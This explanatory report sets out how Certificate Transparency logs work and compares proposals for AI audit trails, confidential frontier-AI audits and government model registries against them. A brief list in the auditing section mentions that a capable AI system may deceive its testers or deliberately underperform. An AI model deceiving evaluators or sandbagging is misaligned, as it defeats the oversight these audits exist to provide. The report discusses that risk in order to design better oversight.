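# Public Logs, Audit Trails and Registries for Frontier AI: Proposals Modelled on Certificate Transparency

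## How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which organisations record the security certificates they issue to websites. Engineers at Google published the design in 2013, and the major browsers now refuse to open a site whose certificate lacks evidence of logging. Anyone can read the logs and check that their operators have not altered or removed entries, so the logs are useful even to people who do not trust the operators.

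Since 2020, researchers, standards bodies, companies and legislators have proposed comparable records for artificial intelligence. Some would record how a developer built a model. Others would record which tests the developer ran, what its systems did in use, or why it released or withheld a model. Many of these proposals cite Certificate Transparency as their precedent, but a proposal can copy some parts of it without the rest.

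### Why one bad certificate matters

When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends it a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser accepts the file because it is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose signatures browser makers have agreed to accept. Someone who obtains a false certificate for a site, and can divert traffic, can pose as that site and read what visitors send. Each browser relies on a list of authorities, and as a rule any of them can sign a certificate for any site, so the safety of every site depends on the worst-run authority on the list.

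In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack. The intruder entered the outer part of DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed one that covered every address under google.com. By the time someone posted that certificate publicly, on 28 August, attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, a rough guide to the number of people affected, and 95% of the addresses were in Iran.

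The investigators identified 531 false certificates. They could not rule out more from a lack of suspicious log entries, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. There was no public list where Google could have looked for the most damaging certificate, which carried its name.

### Digests, signatures and Merkle trees

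Three pieces of cryptography make a better log possible. The simplest is the digest, or hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Certificate Transparency uses the SHA-256 function, which turns an input of any practical size into 32 bytes. If one character of the input changes, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A person who keeps only a file's digest can check years later whether the file has changed.

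A signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. If a log operator signs two contradictory statements, the signed statements can therefore be used as evidence against the operator.

An operator could sign one digest of the whole log, but a reader who wanted to check a single entry would then have to download everything. A Merkle tree removes that burden by taking digests of digests. For a log with eight entries it looks like this, where H5 is the digest of entry 5, H5-6 is the digest of H5 and H6 joined together, and so on upwards:

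```
                   root
             /              \
          H1-4              H5-8
         /    \            /    \
      H1-2    H3-4      H5-6    H7-8
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     H1  H2  H3  H4    H5  H6  H7  H8
```

The root depends on every entry beneath it. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

Suppose a reader has entry 5 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which here consists of three digests: H6, H7-8 and H1-4. The reader then computes

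- H5 from the entry itself,
- H5-6 from H5 and H6,
- H5-8 from H5-6 and H7-8,
- the root from H1-4 and H5-8.

If the result equals the signed root, entry 5 is in the tree. The reader can check this without seeing the other seven entries or taking the operator's word for anything. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) adds a byte of value 0 to the front of each entry, and a byte of value 1 to the front of each pair of digests, before hashing them. Without these prefixes, a cheat could present the joined digests H5 and H6 as an entry.

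Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one digest to the proof. The proof for a log of 16 entries contains four digests, and the proof for a log of 2^30 entries, just over a billion, contains 30. Each digest is 32 bytes, so the larger log's proof is 960 bytes, about the size of 160 words of English text.

An inclusion proof covers only one state of the log, so the operator could later sign a new root for a tree that omits entry 5. A consistency proof rules this out. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the digest of H1-4 and H5-6. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The reader recomputes the old root from the first two digests and the new root from all three. If the operator had later changed entry 2, H1-4 would have changed too, and no single value of H1-4 would produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues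 show that a consistency proof needs at most one more digest than the height of the tree, or at most 31 for a billion entries.

### One certificate's path

Before an authority issues a certificate, it makes a precertificate, a draft that has the same details but that browsers reject. It sends the draft to several logs, as agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) describes. Each log checks that the draft traces back to a known authority, which keeps out spam, and returns a signed receipt called a signed certificate timestamp. In the 2013 design, the receipt is a promise that the log will add the certificate to its tree within a fixed time, by convention 24 hours. The authority copies the receipts into the finished certificate and gives it to the site's owner.

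When a visitor opens a site, the browser checks the receipts against the public keys of the logs it recognises. It does not normally ask a log for an inclusion proof, because the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the visitor was opening. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two different logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer, and the logs must have at least two separate operators. If the receipts don't meet these requirements, the visitor sees an error page.

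A monitor downloads every new entry in a log, rebuilds the tree to check that its root matches the signed one, and looks for certificates issued for the domain names it covers. It has to download every entry rather than search for particular names because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned every match. Some site owners run their own monitors, while others pay a service such as Cert Spotter, whose operator keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database. An owner who finds an unexpected certificate can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority. Logs do not check whether a certificate is false, so they will accept a false one if a known authority has signed it.

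The system's only incentive for authorities to log their certificates is that browsers reject unlogged ones. Google first required logging in 2015 for "extended validation" certificates, the kind with the most identity checks, and extended the requirement to all public certificates in April 2018, according to the authority DigiCert (2026). A certificate that produces an error page in Chrome is almost useless to a website. Browsers enforce the requirement automatically, without a regulator having to act. In December 2025, agwa.name found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all mainstream browsers rejected, because the authorities had used logs that not every browser recognised yet or had garbled the receipts. Several AI services now enforce logging in the same way, with client software that won't send data to a server running unlogged code.

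### The standards, and the logs in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued the 2013 design as an "experimental" document, RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), published as RFC 9162, formally replaced it in 2021. It sets out the procedures for checking proofs step by step and changes several data formats. The new formats were incompatible with everything already running, and the new version was "dead-on-arrival", according to agwa.name. Operators stayed with the 2013 version until the costs of running it became a problem.

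Those costs came from growth in the number of certificates. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services, with each six-month portion filling 7 to 10 terabytes of database storage. Readers who tried to copy a whole log sometimes overloaded it, so operators set rate limits, which slowed the monitoring that the logs exist to support. Several important logs also missed the promised 24-hour deadline, and browsers can stop accepting a log that does so.

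The engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested the replacement, called Static CT, in 2023. It stores the tree as plain files, or tiles, of 256 elements each, which any web server or cache can serve without computing anything. A static log also issues its receipt only after adding the certificate to the tree, so the receipt is no longer a promise to add it later. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs at the end of November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for 28 February 2026. Also in November 2025, DeBlasio (2025), writing for Chrome's team in *Discussion*, cited rapid adoption and proposed dropping the rule that every certificate needs at least one receipt from an old-style log.

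Individual logs are temporary. Each accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, usually six months long, so eventually all its certificates have expired and the operator can close it. An append-only log is therefore not guaranteed to be kept. This matters little for certificates, but it could matter a good deal for records meant to settle a dispute ten years later.

### Six features to measure other proposals by

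Taken apart, the system has six features that a proposal for AI could copy or omit:

1. Provable append-only history. Short proofs let outsiders check that nobody has altered or removed an entry.
2. An independent operator. The party whose conduct the log records does not control the log.
3. Public reading. Anyone can read every entry without asking permission.
4. Defence against split views. Something stops or exposes an operator that shows different versions of the log to different people.
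5. Refusal of unlogged items. The relying party, meaning whoever acts on the item, rejects it if it is not in the log.
6. Readers able to spot a wrong entry. Somebody looks at the entries and knows enough to recognise a false one.

Once people have saved the root hash of a Certificate Transparency log's tree, the operator cannot secretly change the entries it covers, even to correct a mistake. In September 2025, a software bug put wrong data into two entries of a new log run by IPng, so IPng retired the log and started another.

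Logs are not always independent of the certificate authorities whose certificates they record. Let's Encrypt, DigiCert, Sectigo and Google all issue certificates and also run logs, and Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (April 2026) showed DigiCert and Sectigo each using their own logs alongside Google's. As a safeguard, Chrome requires certificates to use logs run by two operators, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires operators to be organisationally independent of one another. Only five organisations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*.

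Public logs can also reveal private information, since a certificate may contain the name of an unannounced product or an internal server. Site owners asked for a way to hide names, and Chrome's developers refused. They argue in Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* that any method of hiding names would also help attackers, and that open logs had exposed problems at many certificate authorities, often problems the authorities had not known about. AI companies will raise the same objection with more at stake, because their records may contain trade secrets or details of dangerous capabilities.

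Split views are the weakest point of the original design. A dishonest operator could maintain two trees, one with a false certificate for the victim's browser and one without it for the monitors. Each tree would be valid and pass every inclusion and consistency check, so only a comparison of their roots would reveal the deception. The 2013 specification assumed that browsers, monitors and others would exchange the signed roots they had seen, a practice it called gossip, but left the method to a later document. The 2021 version still does not define a method. It concludes that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, although the first version described the system as using "untrusted logs".

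Chrome has filled the gap with its own measures. For years it required one receipt to come from a Google log, so that Google held a copy of everything. It dropped that rule in April 2022, a year after it began auditing receipts (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*). Google also tests whether each log looks the same from every vantage point. These checks depend largely on one company.

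Newer logs outside the certificate system use witnesses, which are independent parties that remember the last root they signed for a log and sign a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a client can require signatures from a quorum, say three of five witnesses, before it accepts a root. Two conflicting versions of the log would then need six signatures in total, so at least one of the five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do. In general, the method works if the number of corrupt witnesses is less than twice the quorum minus the total number of witnesses. A single corrupt witness can therefore defeat a quorum of three of five, but an attacker needs three to defeat a quorum of four of five.

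Witnesses were still new in 2026. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page listed one for testing and one for staging, with the production witness under construction. Their job is also narrow. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* points out that a witness to a log of device software cannot tell whether the software is legitimate.

### Unaltered, complete, true

Calling a logged record "verifiable" can mean that nobody has changed the entry since the operator recorded it, that the log contains everything it should, or that the entry's claims are correct. Merkle trees let people check only the first. The other two depend on the people and rules around the log.

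Certificate Transparency achieves limited completeness by having browsers reject unlogged certificates. Authorities could always issue such certificates, but they would not work in Chrome. DigiCert offered them to customers who wanted secrecy, then withdrew the option in June 2026. That month, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) began requiring authorities to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. Logging the finished certificate is still only recommended, although DigiCert's notice describes it as compulsory. Outsiders cannot detect a breach of the new rule by reading the logs, because the evidence would be a missing entry. Chrome also stops rejecting unlogged certificates if its list of logs has not been updated for 70 days. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* explains that an authority could in theory collude with two log operators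 to obtain receipts for a certificate that never becomes public.

Engineers are now trying to close the gap with a certificate that has public logging built into it, which Benjamin, O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Merkle Tree Certificates*. The authority signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, and the browser receives a proof that the certificate is included in that tree, so a certificate of this kind could not exist without being logged. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) reports a trial with the network company Cloudflare and a plan to open the scheme to more authorities in the third quarter of 2027.

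Both methods work because a certificate has no effect until a website presents it to a browser, which can reject it. Many of the things one might want an AI company to record never go through a similar check. For example, a company can run a safety test, dislike the result and file it away without any outside program checking whether the test was logged.

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* states, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Who can detect a false entry depends on what the log records. The programming language Go has a public log that ties each version of a software package to one digest, so anyone can scan it for a version with two. With certificates, only the owner of a domain name can say for certain whether they requested one for it.

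The owner also has to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025 an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used directory service that Cloudflare runs, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, and the SANS Internet Storm Center remarked that Cloudflare should have been able to find them there. Cloudflare, which operates a log itself, learned of them from outsiders around 3 September 2025, when Zhang (2025) reported them publicly in *Incident Report*. By then the first had been public for about a year and a half, and three were still valid. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no sign that anyone had abused them.

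## Policy papers on verifiable claims and audit trails since 2020

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published principles they promised to follow, but outsiders had few ways of telling whether they did. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made ten recommendations for giving outsiders better evidence, including outside audits, rewards for people who report safety flaws, and audit trails. The report has 59 authors from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes, and it grew out of a 2019 workshop in San Francisco.

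"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" centres on the verifiable claim, which it defines as a statement that is precise enough to be falsifiable and that evidence and arguments can support or undermine. This meaning is looser than in cryptography, where an inclusion proof either reproduces the root of the tree or fails. Evidence can only make it more or less likely that a developer has kept a promise to "assess and report any harmful societal impacts" of its systems.

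For claims of this sort, Brundage and colleagues borrow a method from aviation and nuclear safety called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. An engineer starts with a broad claim, such as that a power plant is safe, and breaks it into smaller claims. The engineer then links each one to test results or design documents with an explicit argument that a regulator can challenge. An audit trail would supply some of that evidence.

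The authors don't expect verifiable claims to be enough. Broad claims usually matter more to the public than narrow ones, but they are harder to verify. People may also fail to check claims that they could, as when Cloudflare missed the false certificates for its own address. Someone who proves a claim false may have no power to make the developer change anything. Browser makers have that power over certificate authorities, but the authors think similar power over AI developers will require regulation.

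### What the 2020 audit trail would record

Brundage and colleagues use "audit trail" to mean a traceable record of what a system does when it runs, which may also cover how people designed and tested it. The trail could start when people decide what problem a system should solve and continue through training, development and the analysis of accidents. Later proposals for lifecycle audit trails add management's decisions about risk.

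The authors give two precedents. A flight data recorder captures several kinds of data every second, so investigators can reconstruct what happened to an aircraft. IEC 61508, a safety standard that nuclear power and many other industries have to follow, requires developers to document how the safety requirements for the whole system lead to those for the software, how these lead to the software's design, and which tests cover the design. An inspector can then pick any requirement and ask to see the test for it.

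Neither precedent has much in common with Certificate Transparency, which the text of the 2020 report never mentions. The report's pages on audit trails mention tamperproofing once, in a list of things for standards writers to balance that also includes efficiency and completeness. For tracing changes to individual documents, the report suggests tools such as GitHub, although the owner of a GitHub repository can normally rewrite its history.

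The authors recommend that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. No such standard existed in 2020, although developers could already produce much of the material for an audit trail, including code changes, logs of training runs and everything a model had output. The authors also want any standard to be free to read, since standards bodies often charge for access. They leave the format of the log and the choice of operator to the standards writers.

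Two other parts of the report come closer to the features of Certificate Transparency. One is a recommendation that developers measure precisely how much computing power a project uses. If an auditor found that a company had more computing power than its reported project had used, the auditor could ask what the rest was used for. A record of what the machines did might therefore reveal that an entry is missing from a log, which the log itself can't show.

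The other is an appendix on Google's Project Oak, an open-source system for controlling what happens to data after someone shares it. Oak keeps data in enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, which are parts of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Before one enclave sends data to another, it requires a remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the other is running. Much like the browser, it automatically refuses unless that software is the genuine Oak program and will obey the policy attached to the data. According to the appendix, Oak also uses "binary transparency", a term that usually means listing the digests of released software in a public log. Some AI services now combine the same parts to log confidential model weights and prompts.

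### DeepMind's ledger for hospital data

The audit-trail pages cite one project built around a Merkle tree. Suleyman and Laurie (2017) announced it in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* on behalf of DeepMind, Google's AI company, which was processing patient records for British hospitals. Each time DeepMind's software used a piece of data, it would add an entry to a ledger recording which data and why. An entry might record that the software had checked a blood test against the health service's algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury.

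The ledger would be a Merkle tree, so DeepMind could not alter an old entry undetected. Suleyman and Laurie rejected a blockchain, in which many participants maintain a ledger by consensus. They considered it wasteful because hospitals and national health bodies already had people's trust and could check the ledger themselves. Authorised hospital staff would search the ledger in real time through a website, and the hospitals might set alarms for unusual uses. Patients or patient groups might get access later.

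Ben Laurie connects all three projects. He co-wrote both versions of the Certificate Transparency specification, and at the time of the announcement he was DeepMind's head of security and transparency, according to Digital Health News' *Google's DeepMind building health data audit tool to counter transparency fears*. He also co-wrote the 2020 report, which has 59 authors. The report cites his Merkle-tree ledger, but its recommendation on audit trails does not include a public log or a Merkle tree.

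People reading the hospital ledger could recognise a wrong entry because a hospital knows which uses of its data it has approved, just as a domain owner knows which certificates it has requested. Most AI logs lack this advantage. Making sure the ledger was complete was harder, because a program can read a database without passing an outside check like a browser's check on certificates. Suleyman and Laurie wrote that the concept "falls apart" if someone can use data without creating an entry. They planned to rule this out with mathematical proofs about the software and expert audits of the code and data centres, and were also interested in ways to guarantee the hardware.

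DeepMind hoped to have the first pieces of Verifiable Data Audit running in 2017. *DeepMind Health*, by the design studio Projects by IF, describes user research and prototyping. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues still listed Verifiable Data Audit among "proposed projects".

Later papers were more explicit about protecting the record. *Catastrophic Liability* (May 2025) and *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025) both call for tamper-evident or append-only records. Such a record has the first of the six features, but somebody would still have to decide who runs the log, who may read it, and what happens when a company leaves something out.

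Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that tools for analysing data without exposing all of it could support outside scrutiny and audits of AI. They advised designers to treat the goals of AI governance as one system of information flows, because separate solutions might leave gaps.

### The case for confidential audits

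The 2020 report recognised that developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public, and suggested giving auditors privileged access to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) develop that suggestion into a full alternative to public records. Miles Brundage is the lead author of both papers.

They argue that published information can't justify trust in the most advanced AI companies, however much of it there is. Many of the important details are legitimately secret, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. They expect the problem to get worse, for several reasons:

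- Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where no customer can test them.
- Publishing details of a safeguard, or of how someone might build a weapon with a model's help, can assist an attacker.
- As systems grow more complex, their final outputs reveal less about how they work.
- A capable system may deceive its testers or deliberately underperform.

One proposal is for an independent auditor with deep access to a company's models, records and staff to check the company's claims and publish a conclusion. The proposal compares this to financial auditing, in which companies show outsiders very sensitive information under strict terms. The audit would cover the whole company, because a favourable finding about one product can mislead. For example, a company might protect its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, easy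 to steal.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. It gives rough cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors would get | What they could still miss | Cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
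| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, samples of logs, and interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models, training data and decisions | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
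| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, surprise inspections, hardware tests | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They count the evaluation organisation METR's review of a risk report from the AI company Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits.

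The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is for cases where a company with plenty of resources may be trying hard to cheat. The paper takes that standard from arms control and suggests it might one day be necessary to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

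The paper calls the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An AAL-3 auditor has to account for a company's computing power well enough to notice a secret training run, which the paper considers technically challenging. The auditor also needs somewhere to examine valuable models without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested software for this with secure enclaves on Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. Both levels also make heavy organisational demands, because an outside body would have to inspect the audits and someone other than the audited company would have to pay for them.

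Logs appear at three of the four levels. At AAL-2, auditors see samples of training and testing logs. At AAL-3, the logs come with "cryptographic provenance", so the auditor can check mathematically where they came from. AAL-4 calls for tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure. These records are for the auditors, and the public would see a summary that the auditor has confirmed to be fair. The paper also suggests a public website listing each company's safety policies, its lead auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions.

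A weakness of this approach is that the public has to trust the auditor, because few people could repeat a confidential audit. By contrast, anyone who doubts a monitor of certificate logs can download the logs and repeat the work. The paper acknowledges this weakness and cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards arrangements in which audited companies no longer pay their auditors directly.

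Measured against the six features of Certificate Transparency, the three main proposals compare as follows:

| Feature | Suleyman and Laurie, 2017 | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Yes, with a Merkle tree | Left to standards bodies | Tamper-evident logging at AAL-4 |
| Independent operator | No, DeepMind keeps the ledger | Left open | Companies keep the logs, independent auditors check them |
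| Public reading | No, hospital staff only at first | Voluntary disclosure | Summaries of audits only |
| Defence against split views | Hospitals or national bodies check the ledger, with no stated way to compare copies | None for audit trails | Auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use, from AAL-2 |
| Refusal of unlogged items | No, code and data-centre audits instead | Only in the appendix on Oak | Governments could refuse to buy from unaudited companies |
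| Readers able to spot a wrong entry | Yes, hospitals know what they approved | Auditors and regulators | Auditors with deep access |

The 2026 entry on split views concerns the risk that a company shows its auditor a well-behaved model and gives customers a different one, much as a dishonest log operator could show different trees to different users. The proposed defence is a statistical signature, a pattern in a model's outputs that lets the auditor check whether the two models are the same.

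### Publishing a commitment to a secret record

Advocates of public logs answer the argument from secrecy by noting that a log can hold the digest of a record while the record itself stays inside the company. An auditor or court that later receives the record from the company can compute its digest and compare it with the one in the log.

A plain digest isn't always enough to keep the secret. Suppose a company tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks, gets a score between 0 and 100, and publishes the digest of the score. An outsider could compute the digests of all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company picks a random 32-byte value *r*, joins it to the record *m*, and publishes

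*c* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*).

The outsider would now also have to guess *r*, which has 2^256 possible values. To open the record, the company hands over *r* and *m*, and anyone who has both can recompute *c*, which cryptographers call a commitment. The company can't substitute a better score, because it would need to find a second input with the same digest.

A company can use a Merkle tree to commit to many records at once. For 2^20 records, slightly more than a million, the public log needs to hold only one 32-byte root. To open a single record, the company supplies *r*, *m* and an inclusion proof of 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Each record needs its own random value because the proof contains the neighbouring record's digest, from which the person checking the proof might otherwise guess that record's contents.

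The blog post *Legal trust + technical trust = data trusts* describes a similar arrangement for organisations that look after other people's data. The organisation publishes opaque information about the state of its database and occasionally shows the data itself to trustees, who check that it matches the claimed history.

Commitments would be especially useful at the lower assurance levels, where auditors rely on documents that the company supplies. Without a commitment, an employee could rewrite a risk assessment the week before the auditor arrives. The technique is also cheap and needs only the cryptography that certificate logs have used since 2013, so companies could adopt it without waiting for AAL-4. AAL-4 is difficult because it requires capturing everything that happens across a company's machines and proving that nothing is missing.

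A commitment doesn't help with that, since a test that the company never logs leaves no trace. A company could also commit to two versions of a result and later open whichever suited it. An auditor could catch this by counting the entries in the public log and asking the company to open every one. Brundage and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, and an unopened commitment would show which record the company was withholding. A company might still claim to have lost the record or its random value, and then nobody could tell what it had committed to.

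A member of the public who reads such a log learns that a record exists and roughly when the company made it, but not what it contains. The log would not replace the auditor, because only someone with access to the record can judge whether it is true, but it could make the auditor easier to hold to account. If an audit report listed the log entries that the auditor had read, and one of those records later turned out to be damning, investigators could show that the auditor had approved that record and not an earlier, less damning version.

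## Proposals for government registries of frontier models

A company can refuse a confidential audit and publish no commitments, but a government registry would require anyone who wanted to sell an advanced model to file certain facts about it first. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) urged countries to set up such registries and sketched one for the United States. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published the article, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

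They argued that governments needed basic facts before they could decide what else to regulate, and that only the developers knew what they were building and how they had tested it. Even the developers could only guess about their rivals. Some places already have registries, including China, where *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) counts 5,822 entries by November 2025. The United States had none specifically for AI when Hadfield restated the case for one in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026).

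### The Carnegie proposal

The 2023 proposal applies to developers of generative models that exceed a size and capability threshold set slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The developer would keep the model and training files, and the office would have to protect trade secrets. Inadequate or deceptive filings would bring substantial penalties, at least the loss of registration.

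Losing registration would be serious because the proposal would also make it illegal for companies, individuals and government bodies to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers would therefore have a reason to ask a developer for evidence of registration.

In the 2026 paper, Hadfield compares these customers to employers, who face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The rule would also reach foreign developers, who would need registration to sell in the market. It would also give the government an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the office could suspend registrations, and customers would have to stop using the models. That might require software that checks a model's status at each request. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model that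 it downloads and runs only for itself.

### Which models qualify and what developers file

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield is one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. They suggest that a developer should have to register a model that meets any of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that measure computing work.
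- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when running.
- Its training took at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned mainly from data about a high-risk field or has been shown to make dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

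These are example figures, which the authors chose so that no model deployed before January 2024 would qualify. They would prefer to measure dangerous abilities directly, but considered the available tests too weak. The main filings would be as follows:

| Subject | What the developer files | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major departures from standard designs | Details that would let a rival copy the model |
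| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10%, and the average number active in use | |
| Compute | Operations used in training and later adjustments, to within 10% | Locations of data centres |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types, such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests it ran, including attempts to break the safeguards | Any test it chose not to run |
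| Security and monitoring | Protections for the weights, and what would trigger a response after release | |

The developer must file before giving the public access, whether by download or through an online service. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring earlier registration, but a developer still training a model doesn't know its final compute or capabilities, and many experimental models never reach the public.

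Developers would register related models as a family. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by 20% in size, compute, data or a measured dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would report only the version's name. Developers would also have to make a new filing after a fixed time, which the report gives as two years in one passage and three in another. Since developers might put all their models into one family to save work, every version in a family would have to meet the strictest requirements that apply to any of them. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

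Only approved government staff could read the filings. Each model would have a unique identifier, and the public could use a search page to check whether a model is registered. Developers that failed to register a qualifying model would be fined a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed sum per day. Businesses that used a qualifying model without checking its registration would also be fined. The authors expect this rule to work mainly between businesses, because prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money.

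### Customers in the role of browsers

Both proposals depend on customers refusing unregistered models, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Losing customers may matter more than a fine to an authority that sells certificates or a developer that sells access to a model.

Customers would have a harder time checking models than browsers have checking certificates. Chrome requires evidence of logging for every certificate that a public website presents, so missing evidence clearly indicates a problem. A model may be missing from the registry because its developer broke the law or because it falls below the threshold, and customers can't tell which because the relevant figures are confidential. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is registered or doesn't need to be, so customers would be relying on the developer's word.

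A browser also receives the certificate itself, whereas a customer of an online AI service sees only the model's answers and can't tell whether the registered version produced them. Neither proposal requires a digest of the weights. A digest would help people who download a model, because they could compute it themselves, but it would not show that the model was safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, lists as a common misconception the belief that recording such facts makes a model trustworthy.

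McKernon and colleagues propose that the office issue a digital certificate and a visible stamp for each registered model to make checking easier. They compare these to website certificates and the browser padlock, which makes the office the equivalent of a certificate authority, whose signature everyone accepts. Engineers built Certificate Transparency because authorities such as DigiNotar can issue false certificates, but the 2024 design has no equivalent check on the office. Users could detect a forged stamp with no matching entry on the public search page, but not a false entry made by the office.

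*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) deals with the same weakness in software package registries. Its method for replacing signing keys relies on the registry to report honestly when each key was valid. If the registry can't be trusted to do this, the paper suggests committing to the keys in a transparency log.

### What a transparency log would add

Suppose a developer registers a model in March and files a score of 41 out of 100 on a test of how much the model helps with cyberattacks. The office reads the score and does nothing. In June, criminals use the model in a serious attack. In July, the developer changes the score to 18, explaining that the test had counted harmless answers as dangerous. The explanation may be true, but both the developer and the office would look better if the March filing had listed 18.

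A well-run database would keep the old score and the date of the change. Someone with enough access could still alter both, and outsiders would have to take the office's word that nobody had.

If the office ran the registry as a transparency log, it would publish a commitment to the confidential filing in March. In July it would add a commitment to the amended filing, with a public note that it replaces the first. A court investigating the attack could then obtain the March filing and its random value, recompute the commitment, and use an inclusion proof to check that it was in the log whose root independent witnesses signed in March. A consistency proof would show that the current log extends the March log.

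The court would know that the developer had filed a score of 41 in March and changed it to 18 in July. It would still need an expert to say which score was right, and any worse result that the developer had never filed would not be in the log. The public would learn only that the developer had amended its filing a month after the attack, but that would be enough for a journalist or legislator to start asking about it.

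| Feature | Registry as proposed in 2023 and 2024 | The same registry run as a transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Not required | Yes, including amendments and suspensions |
| Independent operator | Independent of developers, but outsiders can't check its conduct | The same office, with proofs that outsiders can check |
| Public reading | Registration status only | Status and commitments, with filings still confidential |
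| Defence against split views | None | Outside witnesses sign each root |
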